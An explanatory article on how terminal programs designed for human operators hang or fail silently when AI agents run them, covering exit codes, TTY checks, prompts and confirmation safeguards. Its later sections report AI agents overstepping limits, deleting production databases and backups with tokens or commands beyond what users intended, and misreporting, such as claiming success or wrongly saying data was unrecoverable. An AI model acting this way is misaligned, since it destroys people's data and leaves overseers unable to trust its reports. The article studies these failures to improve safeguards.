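# How software built for human operators fails silently when AI agents run it

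## How terminal programs address a human operator, and how agents run them

People operate a command-line program by typing its name and a few options in a terminal, then reading the text it prints. Programmers copy files, install packages, run tests and record changes to code this way, and several of the programs they use every day (`ls`, `grep`, `diff`) date from the 1970s. AI agents now run the same programs. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands or other tool calls and reading the results. The software around the model, called the harness, runs its commands and returns their output to it as text.

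Much of what a command-line program displays is designed for a person watching the screen. The program draws a progress bar, colours its errors red, asks "are you sure?", or prints nothing for so long that the user interrupts it. An agent gets only part of this, often with no sign in the text it reads that anything is missing. The agent then acts on a mistaken understanding of what happened, and the supervisor who reads its summary is misled too.

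This is more than a nuisance because so much work now passes through agents. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed inside the company in September 2026, according to Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing, which LeMagIT covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). These figures cover code and research, not commands, but coding agents do much of their work by running commands, and people can watch only a small fraction of them.

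*Command Line Interface Guidelines*, an open-source design handbook by Prasad, Firshman and colleagues, points out that the early UNIX commands were meant mainly for other programs to call, and that the "human-first" command line came later. A typical program today therefore has an older layer of signals that any caller can read and a newer layer of dialogue with a person. Whether an agent notices a failure depends a good deal on which layer reports it.

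### Streams, exit codes, signals and the terminal test

A terminal is the device, now nearly always a window, through which a person types to a program and sees its output. A shell runs inside that window, interprets each typed line and starts the program it names. Bash is a common shell, and the commands below work in it.

Every program starts with three channels, the standard streams: standard input (stdin), standard output (stdout) and standard error (stderr), which the system numbers 0, 1 and 2. By convention results go to standard output, while errors, warnings and progress reports go to standard error. To see the two apart, type:

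`ls /etc /nowhere > found.txt`

This command tries to list two directories, one of which does not exist. The `>` sends standard output to a file, so the listing of `/etc` goes into `found.txt`. The error message about `/nowhere` still appears on the screen because the program writes it to standard error. Without the `>`, both streams appear in the same window, and most users never notice that there are two.

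When a program ends, it returns a number, its exit code. Zero means success and anything else means failure; GNU's *Exit Status*, a chapter of the Bash manual, explains the odd-looking choice by the need for one way to report success and many ways to report failure. The shell keeps the last exit code under the name `$?`, so this line prints an error message and then a number other than zero:

`ls /nowhere; echo $?`

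The shell normally doesn't display a program's exit code, so people rely on the printed message, while scripts check the code. The two can disagree. *AI Agents Are Your New Users* (Garbas, 2026), a programmer's checklist for tool authors, describes programs that print an error but still return zero, the code for success. A person sees the error, but a caller that checks only the exit code continues with bad data.

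Signals are short messages from the operating system to a running program. Ctrl+C sends one, the interrupt, which has the number 2. Start a program that does nothing for a minute, press Ctrl+C, and ask for the exit code:

`sleep 60`

`echo $?`

When a signal ends a program, Bash adds 128 to the signal's number to get the exit status, according to Red Hat's *Bash exit codes with special meanings*. A program interrupted with Ctrl-C (signal 2) therefore returns 130, and one killed with signal 9 returns 137. A user presses Ctrl-C after watching a program for a while and judging, from the time elapsed and a screen that has stopped changing, that it is no longer making progress.

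The last of these basic mechanisms is a test that a program can run on its own streams. A function named `isatty` returns 1 if a given stream leads to a terminal and 0 if it leads anywhere else, according to the Linux man-pages project's *isatty(3) test whether a file descriptor refers to a terminal*. (TTY is short for teletypewriter.) Python offers the same test:

`python3 -c "import sys; print(sys.stdout.isatty())"`

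The line prints `True` when typed as is. With `| cat` added at the end, it prints `False`, because the vertical bar (a pipe) sends the output to another program instead of the window. Many tools change their behaviour depending on this result. Garbas lists some familiar cases: `ls` switches from columns to one file per line, `grep` drops its colours, and Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, adjusts how it pages long output.

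The test assumes that a person is reading if there is a terminal, and that otherwise the caller is a script somebody wrote and debugged in advance. That assumption held for decades, but it doesn't fit agents. An agent usually connects without a terminal, like a script, but it improvises its commands like a person, and it often runs a command for the first time when nobody has checked how that command behaves unattended.

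### What happens when an agent runs a command

The model only writes a command as text in an agreed format, and the harness runs it. Anthropic's *bash tool*, the documentation for developers who build their own harness, describes the exchange. Claude replies with a block that names the command, and the developer's application runs it and sends the output back in another block. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* shows a similar process in its coding agent, Codex. Its sample log records `bash -lc ls` as a "command execution", which means that the harness started Bash to run `ls`.

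An agent's command usually goes through a permission check before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can approve commands one by one, but in auto mode a classifier makes most of these decisions, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A command can therefore be approved without a person seeing it.

The harness then starts a process. Claude Code starts a new one for every command, so variables set in one command don't carry over to the next, as they would for a person at an open terminal. If the agent runs `export MODE=test`, the command succeeds, but the next command runs without `MODE`, and a program that has a default for it will silently use the default. An application built to the specification in *bash tool* keeps a single Bash process alive, so the variable survives.

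While a command runs, Claude Code writes its output to a working file, then reads the file back at the end. Because the output goes to a file, programs that test for a terminal find none. The agent also sees no output until the command finishes, unless the model chose to run it under a separate monitoring tool that passes on each line as it arrives. A person watching a build can see it stall at the fortieth of two hundred files, but the agent gets all the output in one block afterwards, without the pauses.

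Two limits apply to that block, and the first is time. A command gets two minutes by default, and the model can ask for up to ten. When time runs out, Claude Code by default moves the command to the background, where it keeps running, and tells the model so, with the number of seconds and the path of the output file. If the command starts with `sleep`, Claude Code stops it instead.

The other limit is on length. The model receives the full output of a successful command up to roughly 30,000 characters. Beyond that, it gets a short preview of the beginning and the path of a file that holds more. For a failed command, the limit is roughly 10,000 characters, beyond which the model gets only an excerpt from the beginning and end, with no file. If the line that explains a failure is in the middle of a long log, the model may well never see it. *Shape Tool Output For Agents*, a short practitioner's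 note, warns that progress logs and repeated success lines can bury the failure signal even in output the model does receive.

The harness also has to decide what counts as a failure, which it cannot do from the exit code alone. `grep`, which searches text, returns 1 when it finds no match, and `diff` returns 1 when two files differ, but neither result is an error. Claude Code keeps a list of such commands and accepts 1 from them as a valid result. It treats 1 from every other command as a failure, including `pgrep` when no running process matches and `cmp` when two files differ, although these results are not errors either.

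Finally, the text goes back to the model, which uses it to write its next command. How much of the old machine-readable layer reaches the model depends on the harness. *Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), describes standard output, standard error and the exit code as part of what agents receive, so Garbas's claim that agents read standard output and ignore standard error is too general. Even so, the result can omit the reason a command failed. On Linux, for example, a user can cap the memory available to Claude Code's commands. When a command exceeds the cap, the operating system kills it, and nothing in the result mentions the cap.

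Some harnesses run programs in a real terminal. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) compares two research agents, SWE-agent and Terminus. SWE-agent runs each command and waits for it to return. Terminus reads the current screen of a real terminal session, can set its own waiting time, and can interrupt a program that runs too long, much as a person would with Ctrl+C. But programs that detect a terminal turn their human-facing behaviour back on, including waiting for a keypress.

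### One command, run twice

The common command `git log` lists a project's recorded changes, newest first. In a project with a long history, it produces two quite different results.

| | Person at a terminal | Agent in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Paging | One screenful at a time, until the person presses `q` | No paging; Git prints the entire history |
| Colour | Identifier of each change in yellow | Plain text |
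| Branch and version labels | Shown beside the changes they mark | Absent |
| Length | As far as the person cares to scroll | About 30,000 characters, then a preview and a file path |

Losing the colours doesn't harm the agent, and losing the paging helps it, but losing the labels removes useful information. At a terminal, Git's default settings print a label such as `(HEAD -> main)` next to the latest change and `origin/main` next to the last change known to be on the shared server, so a reader can quickly see whether the newest work has been sent there. Without a terminal, Git omits these labels without a warning and still returns zero. The agent can restore them with `git log --decorate`, but only if something prompts it to. Anyone can reproduce the agent's version by typing `git log | cat`.

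### What counts as a silent failure

The missing labels are an omission but not yet a failure, because Git followed its settings. A silent failure gives its caller no signal that distinguishes it from success, an empty result or work still in progress. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses a narrower definition for web services, in which a response has a success status but its content neither answers the request nor indicates that it doesn't. The wider definition applies the same idea to the terminal, where an exit code of zero corresponds to the success status, and adds cases in which the caller gets an empty answer or no answer yet.

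A visible error gives the agent something to react to. `ls /nowhere`, for example, prints a reason and returns a non-zero code. A hang that ends in a timeout is silent at first, because a program waiting for a keystroke looks the same as one that is busy compiling. Once the harness reports that two minutes have passed, the agent knows that something may be wrong but not what, and a slow but healthy build would have triggered the same report. If the harness sets no time limit, the hang stays silent.

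Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases, a shell and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault and graded 2,100 faulted runs against known answers, counting a run as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. When a tool returned only part of the data but reported success, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication, compared with 14.7% after timeouts and 11.1% after non-zero exit codes. In one of the partial-data runs, the agent added up the half of the rows it had received and gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750.

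Timeouts are an imperfect comparison because half of the retries after a timeout succeeded in this experiment, while truncated data stayed truncated. Non-zero exits also persisted, so the gap between 38.3% and 11.1% is more informative. If anything, that gap is too small, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured an earlier step, whether agents treat a bad result as a problem at all. Across six models, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had been tampered with. Compared with that baseline, the wrong value raised the rate by 32 points and the explicit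 error by more than 64.

Both experiments used fairly small or older models, but frontier models can also miss silent failures. Dip and colleagues tested three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on a catalogue service that miscounted its records while reporting success. Without a safeguard, these models gave a wrong count in 70.2% of faulted runs, compared with 74.0% for seven open models. The test was hard because the service returned only a number, and the same wrong number on every repeat, so nothing in the response revealed the error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a compatible result. How often agents assert a value that their tools never returned depends almost entirely on whether the response signals the failure, and agents that learn of a failure report it honestly.

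## Commands that stop and wait for typed input

A command that waits for typed input returns no result until somebody answers. A person at the screen reads the question and types a reply, but an agent often can't tell whether the command is waiting for an answer or running a long build.

Programmers once assumed that somebody would be there to answer a prompt. Merino (2013), in a post on jmmv.dev, saw no harm in questions from a program that finishes quickly, because the user "will be there watching the command prompt". Merino was more concerned about slow programs, which people leave running for hours and come back to find stuck on a trivial question. The post advised asking everything at the start or, failing that, saving the questions for the end or at least announcing them early. In any case, it recommended offering options that answer the prompts in advance or turn them off. Only these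 options help an agent that can't type a reply. Asking at the start works for a person who hasn't left yet, but the agent still can't answer.

### Three states of standard input

Whether an unanswered question makes a program hang depends on what its standard input is connected to. If it is connected to a terminal where no one is typing, or to a pipe that another process holds open without sending anything, the program waits indefinitely because data could still arrive. If the input is closed, the program immediately gets an end-of-file, the sign that no more data will come. In practice, a closed input usually means that the harness has attached `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty.

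Two commands show the difference between the pipe and the closed input:

`sleep 60 | python3 -c "input('Project name? ')"`

`python3 -c "input('Project name? ')" < /dev/null`

In the first, `sleep` holds the pipe open and writes nothing, so Python prints its question and waits a full minute. The second fails immediately with an `EOFError` and a non-zero exit code. That is a visible failure, but only because Python treats the missing answer as an error. Bash is more lenient:

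`read -p "Send usage data? [Y/n] " a < /dev/null; echo "${a:-Y}"`

The second half of the line prints the answer, or `Y` if the answer is empty, which is a common way to write a default. The line prints `Y`. Bash displays such a prompt only when the input is a terminal, so the question never appears, and nothing in the output shows that there was a choice.

Starting Python with no program to run gives a different result in each state:

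| Standard input | What `python3` does | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, no one typing | Prints a welcome banner and waits | A banner, if the harness shows the screen |
| Open pipe, nothing sent | Waits without printing anything | Nothing until the timeout |
| `/dev/null` | Exits at once with code zero | An apparent success with no output |

A yes/no prompt that reads from `/dev/null` receives end-of-file at once, and the program has to handle the empty answer. CLI Agent Spec's *Interactivity & TTY Requirements*, part of an online catalogue of command-line problems for agents, wrongly gives this as an example of a prompt that waits forever. Some programs avoid the problem by checking for a terminal before they ask, but they respond in opposite ways when there isn't one. The command-line tool of RustAuth, a login library, stops with an error that tells the caller to pass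 `--yes`. In bosshogg, an analytics client meant partly for coding agents, the confirmation function returns "yes" without asking, even where the prompt's default is "no", and bosshogg's rules extend this to destructive actions.

The open pipe can also hang programs that never prompt for input. The search tool ripgrep sometimes picks its standard input to search instead of the files on disk, then waits for text that no one sends. OpenAI's Codex therefore attaches an empty input to the commands it runs, as the code change *fix: close stdin when running an exec tool call* explains. The earlier TypeScript version of Codex already did this, but the developers forgot to carry it over when they rewrote the harness in Rust. In January 2026 they closed the input in another part of the harness, *codex-utils-pty* (2026), because ripgrep hung there too. The terminal test can't prevent this hang, since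 `isatty` returns the same result for an open pipe as for `/dev/null`.

An agent can get stuck when a program it starts waits for input. hobaratio's *fix(codex-rescue): append </dev/null to codex-companion task invocation* describes a Codex helper program that could hang when Claude Code started it with its input still attached to the parent shell. A user's shell settings can also cause a hang. Graika's *core: prevent shell_snapshot from inheriting stdin* fixed a case in which Codex ran a startup file, such as `.bashrc`, that tried to read from standard input.

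### Wizards, pagers, editors and other programs that wait

Setup wizards are the clearest example. `npm init`, which creates the description file for a JavaScript project, prints seven lines of introduction and then waits for the user to type a package name. Agent-First CLI's *Non-Interactive Default*, a set of principles for tool authors, notes that `npm init -y` creates the file from default values, so a caller who knows the option can avoid the prompts.

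Prompts that appear only under certain conditions are harder to foresee. In *Github action step getting stuck*, a forum thread, a user reports that `shopify version` printed a version number on their own machine but hung in an automated job. The tool was waiting for a response to a first-launch prompt about whether to enable anonymous usage reporting. An agent in a fresh container launches nearly every tool for the first time, and nothing in the command `shopify version` indicates that a prompt might follow.

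Pagers, such as the one that `git log` opens at a terminal, wait for a keypress without displaying a question. Git usually starts its pager only if the output doesn't fit on the screen, so a command that works in a small test project can block in a large one. The usual fix is to set the variable `PAGER` to `cat`, which prints everything at once.

Commands that open a text editor cause a subtler problem. `git commit` does this when it is run without a message. To prevent a hang, CLI Agent Spec suggests that harnesses set `EDITOR` to `true`, a program that does nothing and returns zero. This works acceptably with `git commit`, because Git finds an empty message and refuses to continue. But `git rebase -i` opens a list of past changes for the user to reorder or combine. With `true` as the editor, Git gets the list back unchanged, changes nothing and reports a successful rebase, so the agent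 has accepted a default without knowing it.

Interactive shells wait for one command after another. The database clients `psql` and `mysql`, for example, open one when started without a query. CLI Agent Spec's *REPL / Interactive Mode Accidental Triggering* warns that an agent may mistake the welcome banner for a sign of success.

Browser logins don't involve standard input, so closing it doesn't keep them from hanging. According to Agent-First CLI, one of Google Cloud's login commands opens a browser tab in an environment where nobody can use it, then times out after several minutes. A March 2026 pull request (a proposed code change on GitHub) addresses a similar defect in Gemini CLI (2026), Google's own coding agent, where logins could hang indefinitely when no person was present.

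It doesn't help against programs that open the terminal device directly, either. On Unix systems a process can reach its terminal through `/dev/tty` even when its standard input, output and error are all redirected, and password prompts often do this. A harness can start the command in a new session that has no terminal, so that the attempt to open one fails at once. CLI Agent Spec is therefore too pessimistic when it gives a timeout as the only remedy on the agent's side. The program still has to handle the failure sensibly. Step CLI, a tool for managing certificates, used to try to open a terminal even where none was available, and its developers have since changed it to check first and print a clearer error.

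### Gemini CLI and the test runner that never finishes

Vitest, a test runner for JavaScript projects, has a watch mode that stays open after the last test and runs the tests again whenever a file changes, which suits a programmer with a second window open. An agent that starts Vitest in this mode never gets an exit code, and if its harness returns output only after a command exits, it doesn't get the test results either.

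Until 2025, Vitest ran in watch mode by default unless the variable `CI` marked the run as an automated build. In March of that year, a developer asked Claude Code to change this, saying that watching is "not so great when run from a non-interactive context". The session is preserved as *vite default run when not tty*. Since Vitest 3.1.2, which included the change, watch mode has been the default only if standard input is also a terminal, as Vitest's *watch* documents.

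This protects agents that run commands without a terminal. But in October 2025 Gemini CLI began running commands inside a pseudo-terminal, which imitates a terminal closely enough for programs to treat it as one (Zahavi and Wotherspoon, 2025, *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*). Vitest's check then detects a terminal and turns watch mode back on. This is probably why Gemini CLI was still getting stuck in Vitest in February 2026, although the pull request that dealt with the problem doesn't give a cause.

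The pull request *Fix issue where agent gets stuck at interactive commands* (gundermanc, 2026), number 18272, followed an earlier fix that had been only "partially effective". It adds a test that gives the agent a project and checks whether the agent starts Vitest with `run` or `--run`, either of which makes Vitest exit after one pass. gundermanc used that test as a guide to reword the instructions that Gemini CLI gives its model. They now tell the model to use non-interactive options for all shell commands and list the right options for Vitest and for `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript tools.

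The test can measure whether the repair works, which was apparently not possible with the earlier fix. But the repair is advice to the model, and the test covers only one program. With a less familiar tool, the model still has to know that the tool might wait for input and which option prevents this.

### Slack CLI: from waiting to an error with the answer in it

Slack spent three years fixing the program rather than the agent. Its command-line tool, which developers use to build Slack apps, first stopped hanging on selection menus in July 2023. According to Slack's *Release: Slack CLI v2.6.0* (2023), when the tool runs without a terminal, it returns an error and suggests an option to use instead. The change was intended for automated builds and did not cover some of the prompts.

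In April 2026, pull request 468, *fix: error in ci when interactive inputs are required* (zimeg, 2026), fixed more commands that wait for typed input. It added a short check before each kind of prompt. Reviewers could test the change with `slack login | cat` and `slack update | cat`, which previously waited for input until they timed out and now fail immediately with a message that the input device is not a terminal. Slack (2026) shipped the fix that month in version 4.0.0.

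An immediate error is much better than a hang, but the Slack CLI's old errors still left the agent to guess what the tool had been asking. When a command needed a team selection, the message recommended `--team` without listing the teams. *feat: agent and scripting friendly non-TTY prompt errors* (mwbrooks, 2026) proposed printing the question along with each possible answer and the exact option that selects it, such as `--team=T0139LMAF8T`, which an agent can copy into its next command. The new errors were introduced in July, and *Release: Slack CLI v4.5.0* (Slack, 2026) lists AI agents among their intended users.

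The tool asks the user to select from a list in 38 places, and the pull request supplied matching options for only two of them, the team and app menus. Elsewhere the agent sees the question and perhaps the choices, but has to work out the option itself. `slack login` asks for a code that a person has to get inside Slack, so mwbrooks suggests that the agent start the login and ask its user for the code.

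### AgentCore CLI: checking the wrong stream

A terminal check works reliably only if it tests the stream that the prompt reads. In pull request 949 to the AgentCore CLI, Amazon Web Services' command-line tool for agent developers, the check tested standard output although the prompt reads standard input, a mismatch that came up in review. The mistake is easy to make, since *TTY*, a page in the documentation for the JavaScript runtime Node.js, still calls checking standard output the "preferred method" for determining whether a program is running in a terminal.

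Usually both standard input and standard output are connected to a terminal, or neither is, but either can be redirected alone. If a person types `tool > log.txt`, a program that checks standard output finds no terminal and doesn't prompt, even though the person is there to answer. The opposite error matters more for automation. If output goes to a terminal but input comes from a pipe that stays open and sends nothing, the check passes, and the program prints its question and hangs.

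Slack's tool seems to have the same mismatch. When its developers test the new errors by piping the output through `cat`, they get an error that the input device is not a terminal, even though the keyboard is still connected. This won't affect most agents, because their harness redirects both input and output.

### What agents do after a timeout

An agent whose command times out may conclude that it was slow and try again. CLI Agent Spec notes that such retries can leave several stuck processes behind. Claude Code normally leaves a timed-out command running in the background, so the first command may still be waiting for input when the second starts.

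An agent can also do the job without the tool. *Your CLI Has a Second User. It Cannot Press the Arrow Keys* (Bircan, 2026) describes an agent that has to add a licence to a project. It runs a licence generator, which displays a search menu and waits for arrow keys. After the timeout, the agent reports that the tool "appears to hang" and either gives up or writes the LICENSE file from memory, with the small errors in the legal text that the generator was built to prevent. A user who glances at the project will then find a licence where they expected one, whereas giving up would at least have told them that something went wrong.

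Bircan, who wrote the generator, presents this as a typical course of events, not a logged run. How often agents substitute their own work after a hang is unknown. The nearest measurement is the rate of fabricated values that Kaynar and colleagues found after timeouts, but a wrong value in an answer is not quite the same as a hand-made replacement for a tool's output.

### Letting the agent drive a simulated terminal

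A harness can provide a terminal for programs that require one. Sometimes there is little alternative, because some of Slack's prompts have no equivalent option, as zimeg acknowledges, and full-screen programs such as the editor `vim` make little sense without a screen. A terminal also lets the agent read a question before answering it, whereas with options it must anticipate the question. Codex can start a process in a pseudo-terminal and send it typed input later, according to its *exec server* documentation.

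In Gemini CLI, the terminal is more useful to the person than to the agent. According to its documentation, when a command needs input, the user presses Ctrl+F to move into it and types. This works well while somebody is watching, which Merino also assumes. Gemini CLI's *Execute shell commands* says users are often better off running programs like `vim` and `top` themselves in a separate window.

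Driving a menu also uses extra tokens. The model has to read the screen, choose a key, wait and read the screen again, using what Bircan calls "tokens per keystroke" for something that one option could have settled. A screen that has stopped changing may show a question or a slow download, so the agent must still judge when to act. Gemini CLI sets the pager to `cat` by default to counter some of the human-facing behaviour that a terminal brings back, according to *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*.

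Even in a pseudo-terminal, the agent may not notice the question. In *Antigravity Issue: Terminal commands hang after approval and UI becomes unresponsive*, a thread about Google's agent-based code editor, one reply attributes the hangs to commands that wait in a pseudo-terminal for an answer to a "Y/N" prompt the agent cannot see. Another participant recommends running the database tool Prisma with the option `--accept-data-loss` to avoid the question.

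## Confirmation prompts before destructive commands

Running Prisma, a tool for defining and updating databases, with `--accept-data-loss` avoids a hang, but it also skips the question of whether the user agrees to lose data. Such a prompt both collects an answer and makes a person review what is about to happen before an action that is hard to undo. An option such as `--yes` or `--force` supplies the answer without requiring anyone to review the action.

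Terraform is HashiCorp's program for creating and removing cloud servers, networks and databases. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Destroy infrastructure*, the command `terraform destroy` first lists every resource it will remove, with its settings, and gives a total. It then prompts the user with "Do you really want to destroy all resources?", warns that there is no undo, and accepts only the full word `yes`. Someone who expected to remove two test servers but sees a database in the list can still stop.

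With `-auto-approve`, Terraform applies changes without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* recommends that automated callers make a plan and review it first. It also documents a cautious alternative, `-input=false`, which turns off all prompts. Terraform then treats a missing answer as "no" and fails, whereas bosshogg treats it as "yes".

Some advice to tool authors addresses only the problem of agents hanging at the prompt. *Your CLI Tool Has a New Primary User. It's Not Human* recommends adding `--yes` to destructive commands because agents "need a way to bypass confirmation". It describes cli-agent-lint, which grades tools on how well agents can use them and checks destructive commands for such an option. Error messages can also lead an agent to skip confirmation. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, quotes one that recommends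 `--force` to run the command "without user interaction". Slack's errors also name the option to use, which helps when the choice is between teams, but `--force` removes the safeguard.

An agent could still ask its user for confirmation, but it might not. *AgentAbstain (2026)*, which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes a task whose instructions escalate from archiving some files to deleting nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash deleted the files, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. This single case doesn't show how often agents fail to ask.

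### DataTalks.Club: a command approved without its list

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` removes every resource listed there. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev recounts that the wrong state file was in place on 26 February 2026. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers programming courses, and was using Claude Code to add a second website to the Terraform project behind the course platform. Claude had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing a network saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

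Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create all of it again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a plan for about a hundred new resources instead of the expected five or six. Claude Code was running with its permission checks off, so it had already started creating them. Grigorev stopped it, then told Claude to delete only the duplicates and to show a list of them first.

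While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the record of the duplicates with the record of the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the job. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command removed the live platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

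At a terminal, Terraform would have listed the live database among the resources to destroy and waited for someone to type `yes`. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command was auto-approved, so nobody had to answer. Terraform still prints its plan when a command is auto-approved, but Claude Code normally passes on output only after a command ends, and by then the database was gone. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, might well have spotted the mistake in the plan, but saw only the command. Amazon found a copy of the backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

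### PocketOS: an API without the dashboard's safeguards

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes a loss two months later at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's staging system, a separate copy for testing. It hit a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file, where Crane had stored it for managing web domains, and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database and its backups.

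A person who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to undo it, but until that week the API deleted volumes immediately, according to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reports in *Postgress volume lost* that they had earlier deleted the wrong volume through the same API call, on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the dashboard queues a deletion and emails a link to restore the data, while the API "bypasses this safeguard".

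The data was gone before anyone at PocketOS could notice. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the events. Crane wants APIs to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message. Typing the name would offer little protection, because an agent that can write the request can also write the name. Approval by text message would at least involve a person, as long as the agent can't access the phone.

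Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the process for creating a token steered users towards one that covered the whole account. Railway later recovered the data, though Crane didn't know this when writing. Its API now also holds deletions for 48 hours.

The best-known earlier case had no technical checkpoint either. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building apps, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives. The app used the same database for development and live data, and the only barrier was the user's written order for a "code freeze", with eleven warnings in capitals. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit now connects the agent to a separate development database and, for most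 apps, limits its access to live data to a read-only copy.

### Prisma's check for AI agents

The command `prisma migrate reset` wipes a database and rebuilds its tables, and `--force` skips the confirmation. In August 2025 Prisma added a check for callers it recognises as AI agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. If one of them tries a forced reset, the command fails with a message such as "Prisma Migrate detected that it was invoked by Cursor", followed by instructions to the agent (Prisma, 2025).

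Prisma's version 7 documentation page *reset* requires the agent to explain what it is attempting, warn that all data will be lost, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for explicit consent. Once the user agrees, the agent sets the variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again. The user therefore confirms in the chat instead of the terminal.

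Since the agent sets the variable itself, Prisma can't verify that the user agreed to anything. An agent that Prisma doesn't recognise can still use `--force`. The check also doesn't cover every command that can delete data. In a 2026 case listed in the AI Incident Database, a Claude Opus 5 agent ran a different command, `prisma migrate diff`, and specified the live database as the "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma wipes on each run without asking. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

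Prisma 8, now the default version, has no reset command. Its `db update` command stops before any change that would destroy data and, when it runs unattended, returns an error listing the operations. The `-y` option accepts only the operations in the current plan. That limits the damage, but an agent that adds `-y` on its first attempt accepts those operations before anyone has read the list. Madden, who works on the tool, argues that removing dangerous commands is better than warning about them, but concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the database's password from connecting directly.

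### Dry runs, consent, versions and undo

A dry run, such as `terraform plan`, shows what a command would do without doing it. At DataTalks.Club it offered little protection because Claude applied the plan immediately. Terraform can also save a plan to a file for a person to inspect, and later carry out exactly the operations in it. Passing that file to `terraform apply` counts as approval, so Terraform runs it without a confirmation prompt. A person or the harness therefore has to block `terraform apply` until someone has read the plan.

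Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each state file has an identifier for the series it belongs to and a number that rises with each new version, and both must match the plan. If a plan to destroy the duplicates at DataTalks.Club had been saved before Claude unpacked the archive, Terraform would almost certainly have rejected it, because the two state files came from different series. Terraform would have accepted a plan made afterwards, but that plan would have included the live database among the resources to destroy.

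Saxton (2026), in *The best thing I did for my agents*, uses the same idea for updating services on a home server. The update tool takes the service's name and the version that Saxton approved, reads the current version again, and refuses if it has changed, because then, Saxton writes, "my yes belongs to a different question". This adds one read before each change.

*Approve What, Exactly? (2026)* tests a stricter form, where an approval covers only the exact effect shown to the approver. With simulated approvers, the agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks, averaging 0.75 prompts per task. But an attacker could still avoid approval by splitting a payment into small enough pieces. This worked every time unless the policy also capped the total. Tying approvals to an effect or a version wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because no one had approved anything there.

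Requiring the agent to quote the user's consent might have worked, because there was nothing to quote. A harness could compare the quotation with the user's messages, which Prisma can't do from a variable. Deciding what the user's words cover is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the mode's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted a vague request as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Grigorev's consent would have passed such a check too, because it covered `terraform destroy`, though not the destruction of the live platform.

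*You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* tests a related gate on agents that had done a task correctly before a user falsely accused them of a mistake. The gate blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. It cut the rate at which agents undid correct work from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule requiring such evidence cut it to 13.2%. But the PocketOS agent deleted the volume despite having written rules against destructive actions.

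Reversible deletion is the only one of these remedies that works when nobody notices the mistake in advance. Someone still has to notice it before the undo period ends, and the agent may not mention what it did. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say (2026)* gave agents tools that returned incomplete lists, so a second record might also fit the user's request. In one set-up, four of 13 agents were 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to go ahead when the action was reversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the possible second match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An email sent directly to the owner, like the one from Railway's dashboard, doesn't depend on the agent reporting what it did.

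An undo command also needs something to restore. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both had backups, but in each case the deletion removed them too. *Can You Undo It? (2026)* therefore calls for other safeguards besides an undo command before an agent acts alone, including a saved copy of the earlier state, a tested way to restore it and protection for any work done since. Actions with effects outside the system, such as sending a payment, need a check beforehand.

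### Do people read the prompts?

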